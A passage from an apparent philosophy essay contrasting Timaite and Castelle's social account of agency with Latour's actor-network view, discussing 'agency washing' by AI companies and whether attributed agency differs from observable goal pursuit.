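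Their view is easy to confuse with the sociologist Bruno Latour's, since neither confines agency to human minds. For Latour, an actor is anything that makes a difference, and in a passage that Timaite and Castelle quote, he complains that the usual notion of action leaves no room for hammers, baskets and door closers. A rock that blocks a road is an actor in this sense because drivers have to go round it, whether or not anyone regards it as an agent. For Timaite and Castelle, the rock is an agent only if people treat it as one. Latour's idea is useful for finding everything that contributed to an event, but it doesn't distinguish a thermostat from the screw that holds it to the wall, since both affect the temperature.

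Timaite and Castelle's main complaint about Latour's approach is political. They cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who argued in 1994 that attributing agency to non-humans can deflect attention from the people in charge. They fear that AI companies will do this on purpose. If a company sells a program as an autonomous agent and the program causes harm, the company can try to blame the program. Legal personhood for AI systems would make this easier, and Timaite and Castelle warn that it could lead to "agency washing".

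It is reasonable to worry that companies will use the word "agent" to avoid blame. But a program's being an agent doesn't excuse its maker, just as a dog's being an agent doesn't excuse someone who releases it in a playground. If anything, a company is more responsible when it knows its product pursues goals by routes nobody has checked. Companies can also avoid blame by denying that a product is an agent, for example by calling it a mere tool and accusing the customer of misusing it. The public may also be harder to mislead than companies hope. Timaite and Castelle mention experimental research suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable.

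The best reply to the social view is that it answers a different question. Sociologists are well placed to find out who treats a system as an agent, but we have to move the bottle to find out whether the system will still reach for it. Heider and Simmel's students treated cardboard triangles as agents, even though the triangles pursued no goal. Timaite and Castelle could reply that observers also attribute "pursuing a goal". But once we have specified the goal as an upright bottle, people who disagree about whether to call the robot an agent can still agree on whether the bottle is standing.

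The two questions aren't always independent, because the way people treat a system can change what it can do. Timaite and Castelle cite California, which has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to use its roads. Losing a permit takes a car off the road but doesn't change its steering program. A company depends on recognition much more, because it can borrow money and sign contracts only if banks and courts treat it as able to do so. If they stopped, it would lose many of its ways of acting. We could still investigate separately whether banks regard a kettle maker as an agent and whether it recalls its kettles when the handles break.
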